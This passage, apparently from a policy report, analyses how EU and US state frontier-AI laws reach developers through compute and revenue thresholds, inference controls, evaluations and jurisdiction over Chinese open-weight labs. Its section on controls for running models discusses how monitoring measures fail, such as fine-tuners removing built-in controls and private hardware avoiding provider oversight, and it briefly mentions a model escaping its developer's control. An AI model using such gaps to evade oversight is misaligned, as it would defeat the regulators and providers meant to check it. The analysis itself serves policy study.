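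Pistillo and Villalobos would count only inference above the normal amount for a model's size. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations for inference. They treat a thousandfold increase in inference as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which brings the total to 10^26 FLOP. They give the higher inference figure as 10^15, which would be a ten-thousandfold increase, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. They acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult, because hundreds of models trained with only about 10^23 FLOP could also benefit from extra inference in mathematics and coding.

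Ord considers a rule that depends only on the model. It would cover models above 10^26 FLOP, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from a lot of inference. Developers could apply the rule before release. But such training has become common, so the rule might work much like a general threshold of 10^24. It would probably cover GLM-5 and both DeepSeek V4 models.

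### Controls on a running model

A government could regulate inference directly instead of changing the threshold. Ansari assessed twenty ways to do this and found that, for fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in its products.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | With a commercial foundation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what a model does | 6 | 4 | Counting tokens per request; linking requests to an account |
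| Verifying the records | 7 | 4 | Signing an agent's tool calls; reporting evaluation results |
| Restricting use | 7 | 7 | Rate limits; output filters; suspending a customer |

Of the other five, Ansari expects two to be ready in two or three years, including secure hardware that can prove which model produced an answer. Two more need further research, and one is speculative.

A regulator could use some of these records quickly. The providers Ansari studied already count the tokens in each request, with reasoning tokens counted separately, so they could identify accounts that use unusual amounts of inference. This would intrude on privacy more than monitoring training runs does, because the records concern what individual customers do.

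A mechanism with a commercial foundation may still fail to stop a determined opponent. Ansari considered four kinds of opponent (developers, deployers, users, and people who fine-tune or build scaffolding), each at three levels of capability, and found no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove the controls inside it, although the provider's external controls, such as account checks, may remain in place.

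Ansari's ratings are informed judgments, and he did not test the mechanisms against real attackers. He based the ratings on academic papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter review of Amazon's. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, matching Ansari on five and rating the other two more cautiously. Ansari reports a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.74 when small disagreements count for less and 0.53 when all disagreements count equally. Seven mechanisms are too few to draw much from either figure.

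The fifteen ratings assume that a commercial provider is running the model, which is the more important limit for open-weight models. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own machines has no provider to count tokens or suspend their account. Users who need a lot of inference may have to rent chips, so Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check customers' identities. But they also expect more people to run capable models on private hardware as models become more efficient.

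### Training compute as a first filter

Supporters of training thresholds can reply that the thresholds were never meant to measure everything a model can do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Heim and Koessler for the view that such thresholds are an effective first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. Their *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) deals only with computing used in training.

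If strong base models gain the most from extra inference, this filter may still find the right ones. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, while one that solves it 1% of the time has only about a 10% chance. Ord notes that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory, a model that lacks a skill the task requires has to learn it through training, however long it reasons.

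This argument works well for tasks that weaker models cannot do at all. On a task that both models can sometimes solve, extra tries widen the gap at first and then close it. The model with a 1% success rate reaches 63% after a hundred tries and 99% after 500, when the stronger model is also close to 100%.

Strong models may also fall below the threshold. Kimi K2.5 seems to, even though it matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. If strong base models gain the most from extra computing at inference, a model like Kimi K2.5 should gain a lot, but the American filter excludes it.

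A first filter is most useful if regulators have another way to reach the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate them. The state laws have no equivalent, although a legislature could add a capability test. Lowering the threshold would reach more of these models, but it would also cover many harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* already forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26.

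### Whether evaluation duties reach these gains

The EU's duties can cover abilities that a systemic-risk model gains after training. The European Commission expects providers of these models to assess and reduce risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, including while it is in use. So if new scaffolding makes a model much better at hacking, its provider should take that into account. The Commission also considers tools when a provider argues that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced, and strongly advises the provider to describe the tools it expects the model to use.

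The state laws leave more testing decisions to the developer. A large frontier developer must explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but it could test its model with only one attempt at each task and no tools. It has some reason to be more thorough, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model combined with other software if the model materially contributed. A smaller frontier developer's basic report doesn't cover capabilities. It is also unclear whether letting an existing model reason for longer makes it "substantially modified", which would require a new report.

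The number of attempts can change an evaluation's result. If a model has a 1% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, ten test runs will all fail about 90% of the time. An attacker who makes 230 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who reports no successes should also report how many attempts the model had, how long it could reason and which tools it could use. None of the three state laws requires evaluators to report these details.

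The four laws don't require developers to evaluate these gains for models below the thresholds. The EU also exempts some open-source providers from much of the documentation it requires for other general-purpose models. Someone could build a much better agent loop for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which appears to be well below both thresholds. DeepSeek would have no duty under these laws to test the model with that loop unless the Commission designated the model.

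## Applying the revenue test to a developer

A developer whose model passes the American compute threshold must also check whether it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted by the California Legislature, doesn't define "gross revenues", so the phrase presumably means income before costs. The bill doesn't limit this revenue to income from AI or from California. Money from selling shares doesn't count as revenue because it is capital, so a laboratory can raise $3 billion in a year and have no revenue.

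### The time lag

AI companies often announce "annualised" revenue, which is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. This can be far higher than the revenue the statute counts. If a company's monthly sales rise in equal steps from about $4 million in January to $50 million in December, its annualised revenue is $600 million, but its actual revenue for the year is $325 million. It therefore stays in the lower tier for all of the next year.

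Using last year's revenue makes a developer's status easy to predict, but it delays the heavier duties for a fast-growing company. A company that earns $50 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. If its 2027 sales pass $500 million in March, the delay is about nine months. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so the company could release a much more capable model in that time. A company whose sales collapse also keeps the heavier duties until the year ends.

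SB 53 has no grace period for a developer that crosses the revenue threshold. A company that expects its revenue to pass $500 million this year therefore needs a safety framework ready by January, possibly before it has finalized its accounts for the year.

### Who counts as an affiliate

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, so it meets the revenue test through Alphabet's revenue, however little it sells itself.

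Neither California nor New York defines "control" or sets a percentage of shares that amounts to it. A majority owner clearly has control, and an investor with 10% and no special rights probably doesn't. An investor with a large minority stake, board seats and a veto over major decisions is harder to classify. The controller can also be an individual, so if one person controls both a laboratory and a chain of shops, the shops' sales count towards the laboratory's total.

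A takeover can probably end the time lag immediately. If a company that earned $10 billion last year buys a small laboratory in June, the laboratory then has an affiliate whose past revenue exceeds the limit. The text sets no date for identifying affiliates, but this is its most natural reading.

The affiliate rule combines companies' revenue but not their compute. If two sister companies split the training and neither uses more than 10^26 operations, California's law may not treat either as a frontier developer. In New York, a regulator could argue that the sister companies are one developer, because the New York State Senate's text defines a "person" to include a group "acting in concert".

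New York also requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which would help the state work out who controls it. But a developer that considers itself below the revenue threshold doesn't file the list, so the state won't have it when checking whether the developer left an affiliate out of its revenue total.

### What a covered training run costs

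Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^26 operations then costs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

With 20,000 chips, the run would take a little under five months. In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the same formula with ranges for chip utilisation and price. The table shows the results for a run of 10^26 operations at the ends of those ranges.

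| Assumptions | Share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest combination | 35% | $1.50 | $120 million |
| Example above | 40% | $2.00 | $140 million |
| Dearest combination | 15% | $3.00 | $560 million |

These figures cover only chip rental for one run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments. They also assume ordinary pre-training. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because it uses less of the chips' capacity. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the extra cost is very uncertain.

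The cost of the run will probably fall as chips improve. With a newer chip that performed 10^15 useful operations per second and cost $3 an hour, the run would cost about $83 million.

### A laboratory with no sales

A laboratory could raise $1 billion from investors, spend $140 million on this run and have no customers. It would be a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. It would owe a transparency report only if it made the model available to a third party, and access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count.

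| | No sales, model kept internal | No sales, model released | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report | No | Basic version | On release, with risk summaries |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
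| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | No | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois) | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Face civil penalties for breaking these rules | No | No | Yes |

A laboratory that keeps its model internal does not have to publish anything about it. It might use the model to write code or run experiments. The internal-risk summaries cover this kind of use, but only large frontier developers have to send them.

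California may have to rely on the laboratory's employees for information. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to tell the staff who handle safety incidents about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections help only if someone inside the laboratory recognises a danger and reports it.

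Illinois also requires audits of the developers its law covers, with rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A laboratory with no sales doesn't need an audit, even if its model is as capable as an audited competitor's.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and was selling nothing. It had not published a compute figure for any model, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was a frontier developer. If it has since used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and still has little revenue, only the lighter duties apply to it.

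### Universities, non-profits and public bodies

A university can meet the revenue test more easily than a laboratory with rich investors, because tuition, research grants and hospital fees can add up to well over $500 million. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no academic exemption, so if such a university trained a model above the compute threshold, it could face California's heavier duties even if it never sold access to the model.

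New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A commercial spin-out wouldn't qualify, and neither would a California university whose model operates in New York. The National Law Review describes a further condition on the exemption, but the amended text doesn't contain it.

Few universities have enough chips for this to matter. In hearing testimony published by CalMatters, Teri Olle, who spoke in favour of SB 53's public computing cluster, said that Stanford had 300 specialised AI chips and Microsoft had 1.8 million. At the speed assumed above, Stanford's chips would need about 26 years to perform 10^26 operations, while Microsoft's could in principle do it in under two days. If the Legislature funds it, SB 53 provides for planning the cluster, called CalCompute, partly to give researchers more computing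 power. The Act has no academic exemption for a university that uses the cluster to train a frontier model.

University models have so far been much smaller. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its main training run took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the American threshold.

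Non-profits have no general exemption, and the revenue test may treat them more harshly than companies. A non-profit normally records donations as revenue, while a company does not record money from selling shares as revenue. So a $600 million gift could make a non-profit a large frontier developer the following year, but raising the same sum from investors would not make a company one. The statute doesn't settle whether "gross revenues" includes gifts, so a regulator might exclude them. For now, research non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI probably use too little compute to be covered, whatever their revenue. The institute trained its OLMo 2 32B model, released in 2025, with only about 10^24 operations.

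Government bodies are outside New York's law because its definition of a person covers only individuals and nongovernmental organisations. A government that owns a developer therefore isn't an affiliate, and its tax revenue doesn't count toward the revenue test. New York also exempts the Empire AI Consortium, a research computing partnership. The corresponding chapter of California's law, SB 53, doesn't define "person", so it is less clear whether the law covers a state agency there. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government.

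### Research spending

Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the cost of training the models they released. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from stock market listing documents and estimated the training costs. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch estimate.

| Developer and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
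|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are rough. MiniMax's drops to about 12% if the final runs exclude its video models, and Z.ai's spending doesn't include hardware it owns. The shares are also based on dollars spent, so the shares of operations may differ.

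MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million on research compute, but all their final runs together cost about a third of that or less. A $100 million threshold for a single run would have excluded both companies, while the same threshold for research spending would have included them. The laboratory with no sales would meet the single-run threshold with its $140 million run, but its lack of revenue would still put it in the lower tier.

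The laboratory would probably also spend heavily on research. If final runs took the same share of its research compute as at OpenAI, a $140 million run would imply total spending on research compute of about $1.5 billion. At MiniMax's share, the total would be about $620 million. Both totals exceed the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer large.

A test based on research spending is one possible remedy, but it could still miss a company that copies others. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor could skip many expensive experiments by learning from the leaders what works. They expected companies further behind to devote a larger share of their spending to final training runs, which was true of MiniMax but not clearly of Z.ai. They called the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies.

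Under a test based on the cost of a training run, the same run can fall below the threshold as hardware gets cheaper. With the newer chip in the example above, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost less than the $100 million minimum in New York's original definition of a frontier model.

### The case for a revenue line

Supporters of the revenue threshold want to spare new companies the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose a framework, regular risk assessments and an audit cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but a laboratory with no sales has to pay it all from investors' money. The laboratory may also need the same few safety specialists to test its models and write its reports.

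The compute threshold already exempts most small companies, which weakens this argument. In the example, $5 million is less than 4% of the cost of the training run and an even smaller share of the laboratory's research budget. The revenue test mostly helps companies that can afford a training run of more than $100 million but don't yet have many customers.

Protecting competition is a better reason to exempt new developers from the heavier duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that high development costs leave a few large technology companies in control of the market for frontier models. It treated this concentration as a safety problem too, because a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. The heavier duties could make the concentration worse if they discouraged new developers. The size of this effect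 is hard to judge without good figures for compliance costs, and a new developer already has to raise far more money for chips.

Revenue can also serve as a rough measure of reach, because a company with no customers has fewer people who could misuse its model. This works for a company that sells access, but a developer that gives away its weights can have millions of users and no sales. A model can also escape its developer's control, or someone can steal its weights, before anyone has bought access.

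By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether "large frontier developer" covers developers that are "well-resourced", a term that would ordinarily include a laboratory with $1 billion in the bank. The Department could therefore recommend counting capital as well as revenue, but only the Legislature could make the change.

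## Reaching foreign developers of open-weight models

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, whose open-weight models did so well in the 2026 hacking tests, are Chinese companies, as is Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. A law can fail to reach such a company in three ways. The law's wording may not cover developers abroad, courts and regulators may be unable to make the company obey, or the company may obey too late to matter because people have already copied the weights.

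### Where the developer has to be

New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, regardless of where the developer is based. In the New York State Senate's text, deploying a model includes making it available to a third party for copying. A company in Beijing that lets anyone download its weights has therefore arguably deployed the model in New York once somebody there downloads it. "Operating" is broader because the Act doesn't say who has to operate the model. If a New York bank runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, the model is operating in New York even if the developer doesn't know about it.

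The Act's filing rule is narrower. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, so the bank's use would not trigger this duty. The statement must give contact details and the address of any New York office, but the Act doesn't require a foreign developer to name someone in the state who can accept legal papers for it.

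California's SB 53 has no territorial clause. AGORA's copy defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, without saying where. Read literally, the law would require a laboratory in Shanghai that trained one to tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights under California law. A court is unlikely to read it that way, because California courts presume that the legislature did not mean to govern conduct wholly outside the state. They would look for a connection to California, such as a paid service offered to Californians. It is unclear whether a free download would be enough. Illinois courts apply a similar presumption unless a statute clearly provides otherwise.

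The EU rule is easier to apply. Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Supplying a model for free counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, and the European Commission's guidelines include offering it for download from a public repository. A company that sells access to its models and gives away the weights would find it hard to argue that the free version is unrelated to its business.

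Article 2 also covers companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system whose output is used in the EU. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that this rule is mainly meant to stop businesses from avoiding the Act by running their AI abroad and importing the results. The rule could apply to a European company's Chinese office that uses DeepSeek or Kimi for work sent back to Europe. But it concerns AI systems, so it gives regulators little extra power over a developer that only publishes weights.

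### Authorised representatives and the open-source exemption

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative is a person or company established in the EU that acts for the provider under a written mandate. It must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and give information to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

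The Commission can therefore question a representative in the EU, but the Act's fines for model providers don't apply to representatives. A developer that intends to ignore the Act can also ignore the duty to appoint one.

Many open-source developers don't have to appoint a representative, prepare technical documentation or give information to companies that build on their models. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemptions don't apply to systemic-risk models (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

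A foreign open-weight developer whose model is just below the 10^25 threshold may therefore have only the two remaining duties. If the model is just above it, the developer must appoint a representative, produce the full documentation and take on the systemic-risk duties. DeepSeek V4 Pro could be on either side of the threshold.

A developer can also lose the exemption if its licence is too restrictive. The Commission doesn't accept licences that allow only non-commercial use, or that restrict use once a product has a certain number of users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The Commission allows licences to require credit, so K2 probably qualifies for the exemption, but this isn't certain because the requirement depends on a product's scale.

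### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can try to avoid the AI Act by refusing to license its model in the EU. Tencent, another Chinese company, has released Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, the exclusion has to be clear and unequivocal and has to cover building the model into products for the EU market. If another company builds the model into a product anyway and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

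A partial exclusion probably isn't enough to keep a model off the EU market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 denied people and companies based in the EU rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. But it allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with them. Because Meta expected the models to reach European users through these products, it would have trouble arguing that it had kept them off the market.

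The rule ensures that some company is responsible, but that company may be unable to carry out its duties. Suppose a software firm in Munich builds a product on an excluded model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm would have to summarise training data it has never seen and assess the systemic risks of a model it didn't train. It would also be breaking the licence. Most firms would choose another model, so the exclusion works much like a ban for law-abiding businesses, but it doesn't stop criminals from downloading the weights.

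Strict rules may also encourage more developers to exclude the EU. European companies would then lose access to cheap models, and the Commission would lose its authority over the developer, the only organisation that knows how the model was trained. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the duties modest. So far, though, most of the leading Chinese developers have wanted their models to spread as widely as possible. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which has no territorial limits.

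### Suing a foreign developer in an American state

A state can write a law that covers a company in Hangzhou and still be unable to sue it. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. A state's courts can hear a lawsuit against a company based elsewhere only if the company deliberately directed some activity at the state and the lawsuit arises from or relates to that activity.

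Two Supreme Court cases suggest how this might apply to AI developers. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company sold metal-cutting machines through an American distributor, and one injured a worker in New Jersey. The Court held that he couldn't sue the company there, although it had wanted to sell throughout the United States. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Court allowed lawsuits against Ford in Montana and Minnesota over injuries there, because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same car models in those states.

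A developer that only posts weights online for the whole world is more like the English company, while one that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers is more like Ford, at least if the lawsuit concerns the model it sells them. *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) may help California. In that case, the federal appeals court for the western states let a Californian sue an online payments company in California, even though the company treated customers in every state alike. California's state courts don't have to follow that ruling, but they may find it persuasive.

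A federal frontier AI law could cover some foreign developers that New York can't sue, because the Constitution's limits on jurisdiction are more flexible for federal laws than for state ones. The Supreme Court held this in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025).

Even a state with jurisdiction has to deliver legal papers to the developer and collect any penalty. Delivery in China normally goes through a government office under an international treaty, which can take many months. If the developer never appears in court, the state can win by default. But a Chinese court is very unlikely to collect a penalty for an American attorney general, so the state would need to find the developer's money or property in the United States. That would be easier with Alibaba, which has a cloud business there, than with a laboratory that only takes online payments.

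### The commerce-clause dispute

A developer could also argue that the state laws are unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states and with foreign countries, and courts have inferred from this power a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere. It also may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

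The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to bear most of the cost. Pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. The producers also argued that the law's burden outweighed its benefits, and lost by five votes to four. But one justice in the majority agreed with the four dissenters that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.

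*Ross* helps the states. Their AI laws don't discriminate, because they treat developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou alike. If California may restrict pork sales because of how Iowa farmers keep their sows, New York can surely regulate AI models because they could help someone kill New Yorkers. Most of the duties involve publishing and reporting, and a developer can use much the same documents in all three states.

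But a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, while an AI developer usually trains one model for everybody and writes one safety framework for it. The strictest state may therefore in effect set the rule for the whole country. The opinion in *Ross* also distinguished an older case about a state law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. That distinction is a problem for California if a court reads SB 53 as covering developers everywhere.

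MultiState suggests that New York's territorial clause could help protect the RAISE Act from this kind of challenge. The words "developed" and "deployed" probably help, because they describe something the developer has done. "Operating" may not, because it could cover a developer whose only connection with New York is that an unrelated third party runs its model there.

Open weights make the objection stronger. A company can refuse customers from New York on its own website, but it can't keep published weights out of the state, so the only sure way to avoid the Act is not to publish them. A foreign developer has an extra argument, because courts look more closely at state laws that burden foreign trade. In 1979 the Supreme Court used this principle to strike down local taxes in California on Japanese shipping containers. It has been less strict since, and in 1994 it upheld a California tax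 on multinational companies despite foreign governments' complaints.

The state laws would probably survive a legal challenge when applied to a company that sells AI services to the state's residents, but they look much more vulnerable when the company's only connection to the state is that residents download its model.

The federal government may bring the challenge itself. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a White House order is meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If a court struck down one of these laws entirely, American developers would be freed from its duties along with foreign ones.

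### What the Commission can do

The Commission doesn't face these constitutional limits. Its AI Office supervises model providers directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A foreign developer therefore deals with one regulator instead of 27. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the powers in force since August 2026 include restricting access to a model.

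The Commission would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. If the answer isn't good enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 then allows it to demand changes or, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), to have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access to its model or ignores one of these demands.

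Open weights make evaluation easier for the regulator, because the Commission can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's cooperation, which it would need for a closed model. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, etailment reports. It would still need the developer, or someone who had worked there, to find out how much compute went into training.

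Alibaba's revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $4 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. Z.ai's listing documents show revenue of about 312 million yuan, or $43 million, in 2024, so the alternative maximum of €15 million would be more than a third of that.

Collecting a fine is easier when the company has customers and property in Europe. Hancock reports in *EU verwarnt Temu erneut wegen des Vertriebs illegaler Produkte* that the Commission fined Alibaba's shopping site AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 and the Chinese-owned site Temu €200 million in May. It imposed both fines under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The fines show the Commission is willing to fine Chinese companies, but both sites depend on European shoppers. A laboratory that earns almost nothing in Europe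 could leave instead of paying.

When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights remained available to download. A year later, Italy's competition authority closed a different case after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its chatbot could be wrong. A foreign developer may therefore comply with a request that takes little effort even if it rejects a demanding one.

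### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) places this a few weeks after a series of security incidents at major AI laboratories. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

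Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of questions. MLex reports a total of more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says about ten received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. Mondaq's article reports more than 30 for the copyright questions alone.

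Virkkunen confirmed that some of the recipients were Chinese in a Reuters interview carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The Commission hasn't named the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba received a request, or whether it concerned safety or copyright. The interview also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that is the maximum for banned uses of AI, not for model providers.

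A Chinese company might not be free to answer the Commission, because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company could delay by saying it was waiting for permission, and the Commission would have to decide whether to fine it for following Chinese law.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was still gathering information about incidents and had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. No fine or restriction on a Chinese model developer under the AI Act had become public. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urge the EU to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. The groups also want the EU to build the capacity to check what developers say about their compute.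 Such checks would be particularly useful for a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which a developer can sign to show how it meets its duties. None of the four Chinese companies was among the signatories when the Commission first published the list in August 2025. Arab 48's report from October 2026 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but only as examples of signatories, so the Commission's list is the place to check whether any of the four has signed since. Refusing to sign isn't a violation, but a developer that hasn't signed has to show in some other way that it complies.

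### Four Chinese developers

The table applies these tests to the four companies. "Revenue line" means the $500 million test in the American state laws.

| Developer | Revenue line | American state laws | EU systemic-risk rules | Where regulators have leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Unclear, because its founder's hedge fund business may count | V4 Pro is very probably below the compute threshold | V4 Pro may be on either side of the threshold | Its app and paid service |
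| Moonshot AI | Unclear, because of Alibaba's stake | Kimi K3 is very probably below | Kimi K3 is probably covered | Its app and paid service |
| Z.ai | Far below in 2024 | GLM-5.3 is very probably below | GLM-5's base training is below, and GLM-5.3's total is unpublished | Its paid service |
| Alibaba | Far above | No model publicly known to be above | Unclear for its largest models | Cloud and shopping businesses |

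As far as outsiders can tell, the state laws currently cover none of the four developers because their known models are too small, not because they are based abroad. Moonshot wouldn't owe California a transparency report for Kimi K3 even if it were based in San Francisco.

The revenue threshold would matter only if one of them trained a larger model. If Alibaba did, it would owe the heavier duties immediately. Training its Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, or about half the EU threshold. But Alibaba keeps some of its largest models closed and doesn't publish enough about them for a similar estimate.

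Moonshot's status would depend on what "control" means. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot. Later investors have probably reduced that share, but if Alibaba has enough power over Moonshot's decisions to control it, Alibaba's revenue would put Moonshot over the revenue threshold. A state would need to see the shareholders' agreements to decide whether Alibaba has control.

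DeepSeek raises a similar problem. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund manager High-Flyer, so the two companies are affiliates. DeepSeek doesn't publish its revenue, and High-Flyer's depends heavily on the stock market. A fund manager with $8 billion under management that charges 1% a year and keeps 20% of any gains would earn $80 million plus $16 million for each percentage point of return, so a 27% gain would take its revenue past $500 million. If DeepSeek also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, a good year in the markets could make it a large frontier developer.

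Z.ai would have needed more than 11 times its 2024 revenue to pass the revenue threshold in 2025. It could still pass the threshold later if its sales keep growing quickly.

Moonshot is the clearest case in the EU. If K3's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, as seems very likely, Moonshot needs a representative in the EU and owes the full set of systemic-risk duties. It can't use the transition period for older models, because it released K3 in July 2026. Z.ai's position may depend on whether the Commission designates GLM-5.3 as a model with systemic risk. The model's hacking test results would support a designation, although strength in hacking alone might not be enough.

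### Points of contact after release

If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3, the company could take down its official download page and stop selling access in Europe, but existing copies would stay in circulation.

Compliance can still make a difference before a model is released. A developer that has to test the model and reduce its risks first may delay the release, remove some dangerous material from the training data or keep the weights private. Rules can also affect the developer's next model and its own online service. These effects all depend on the developer expecting consequences if it ignores the rules.

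Once a model is public, a government has to act within its own borders, and hosting sites are an obvious place to start. Hugging Face, the most prominent, is an American company. If it removed a model, casual users would find it harder to get, but determined ones could turn to ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, or copy the files from each other. The state laws don't give hosting sites any safety duties, and the Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the site, as its provider. In the US, a federal law called Section 230 also protects websites from many state claims over what other people post, but courts haven't settled whether that protection covers model weights.

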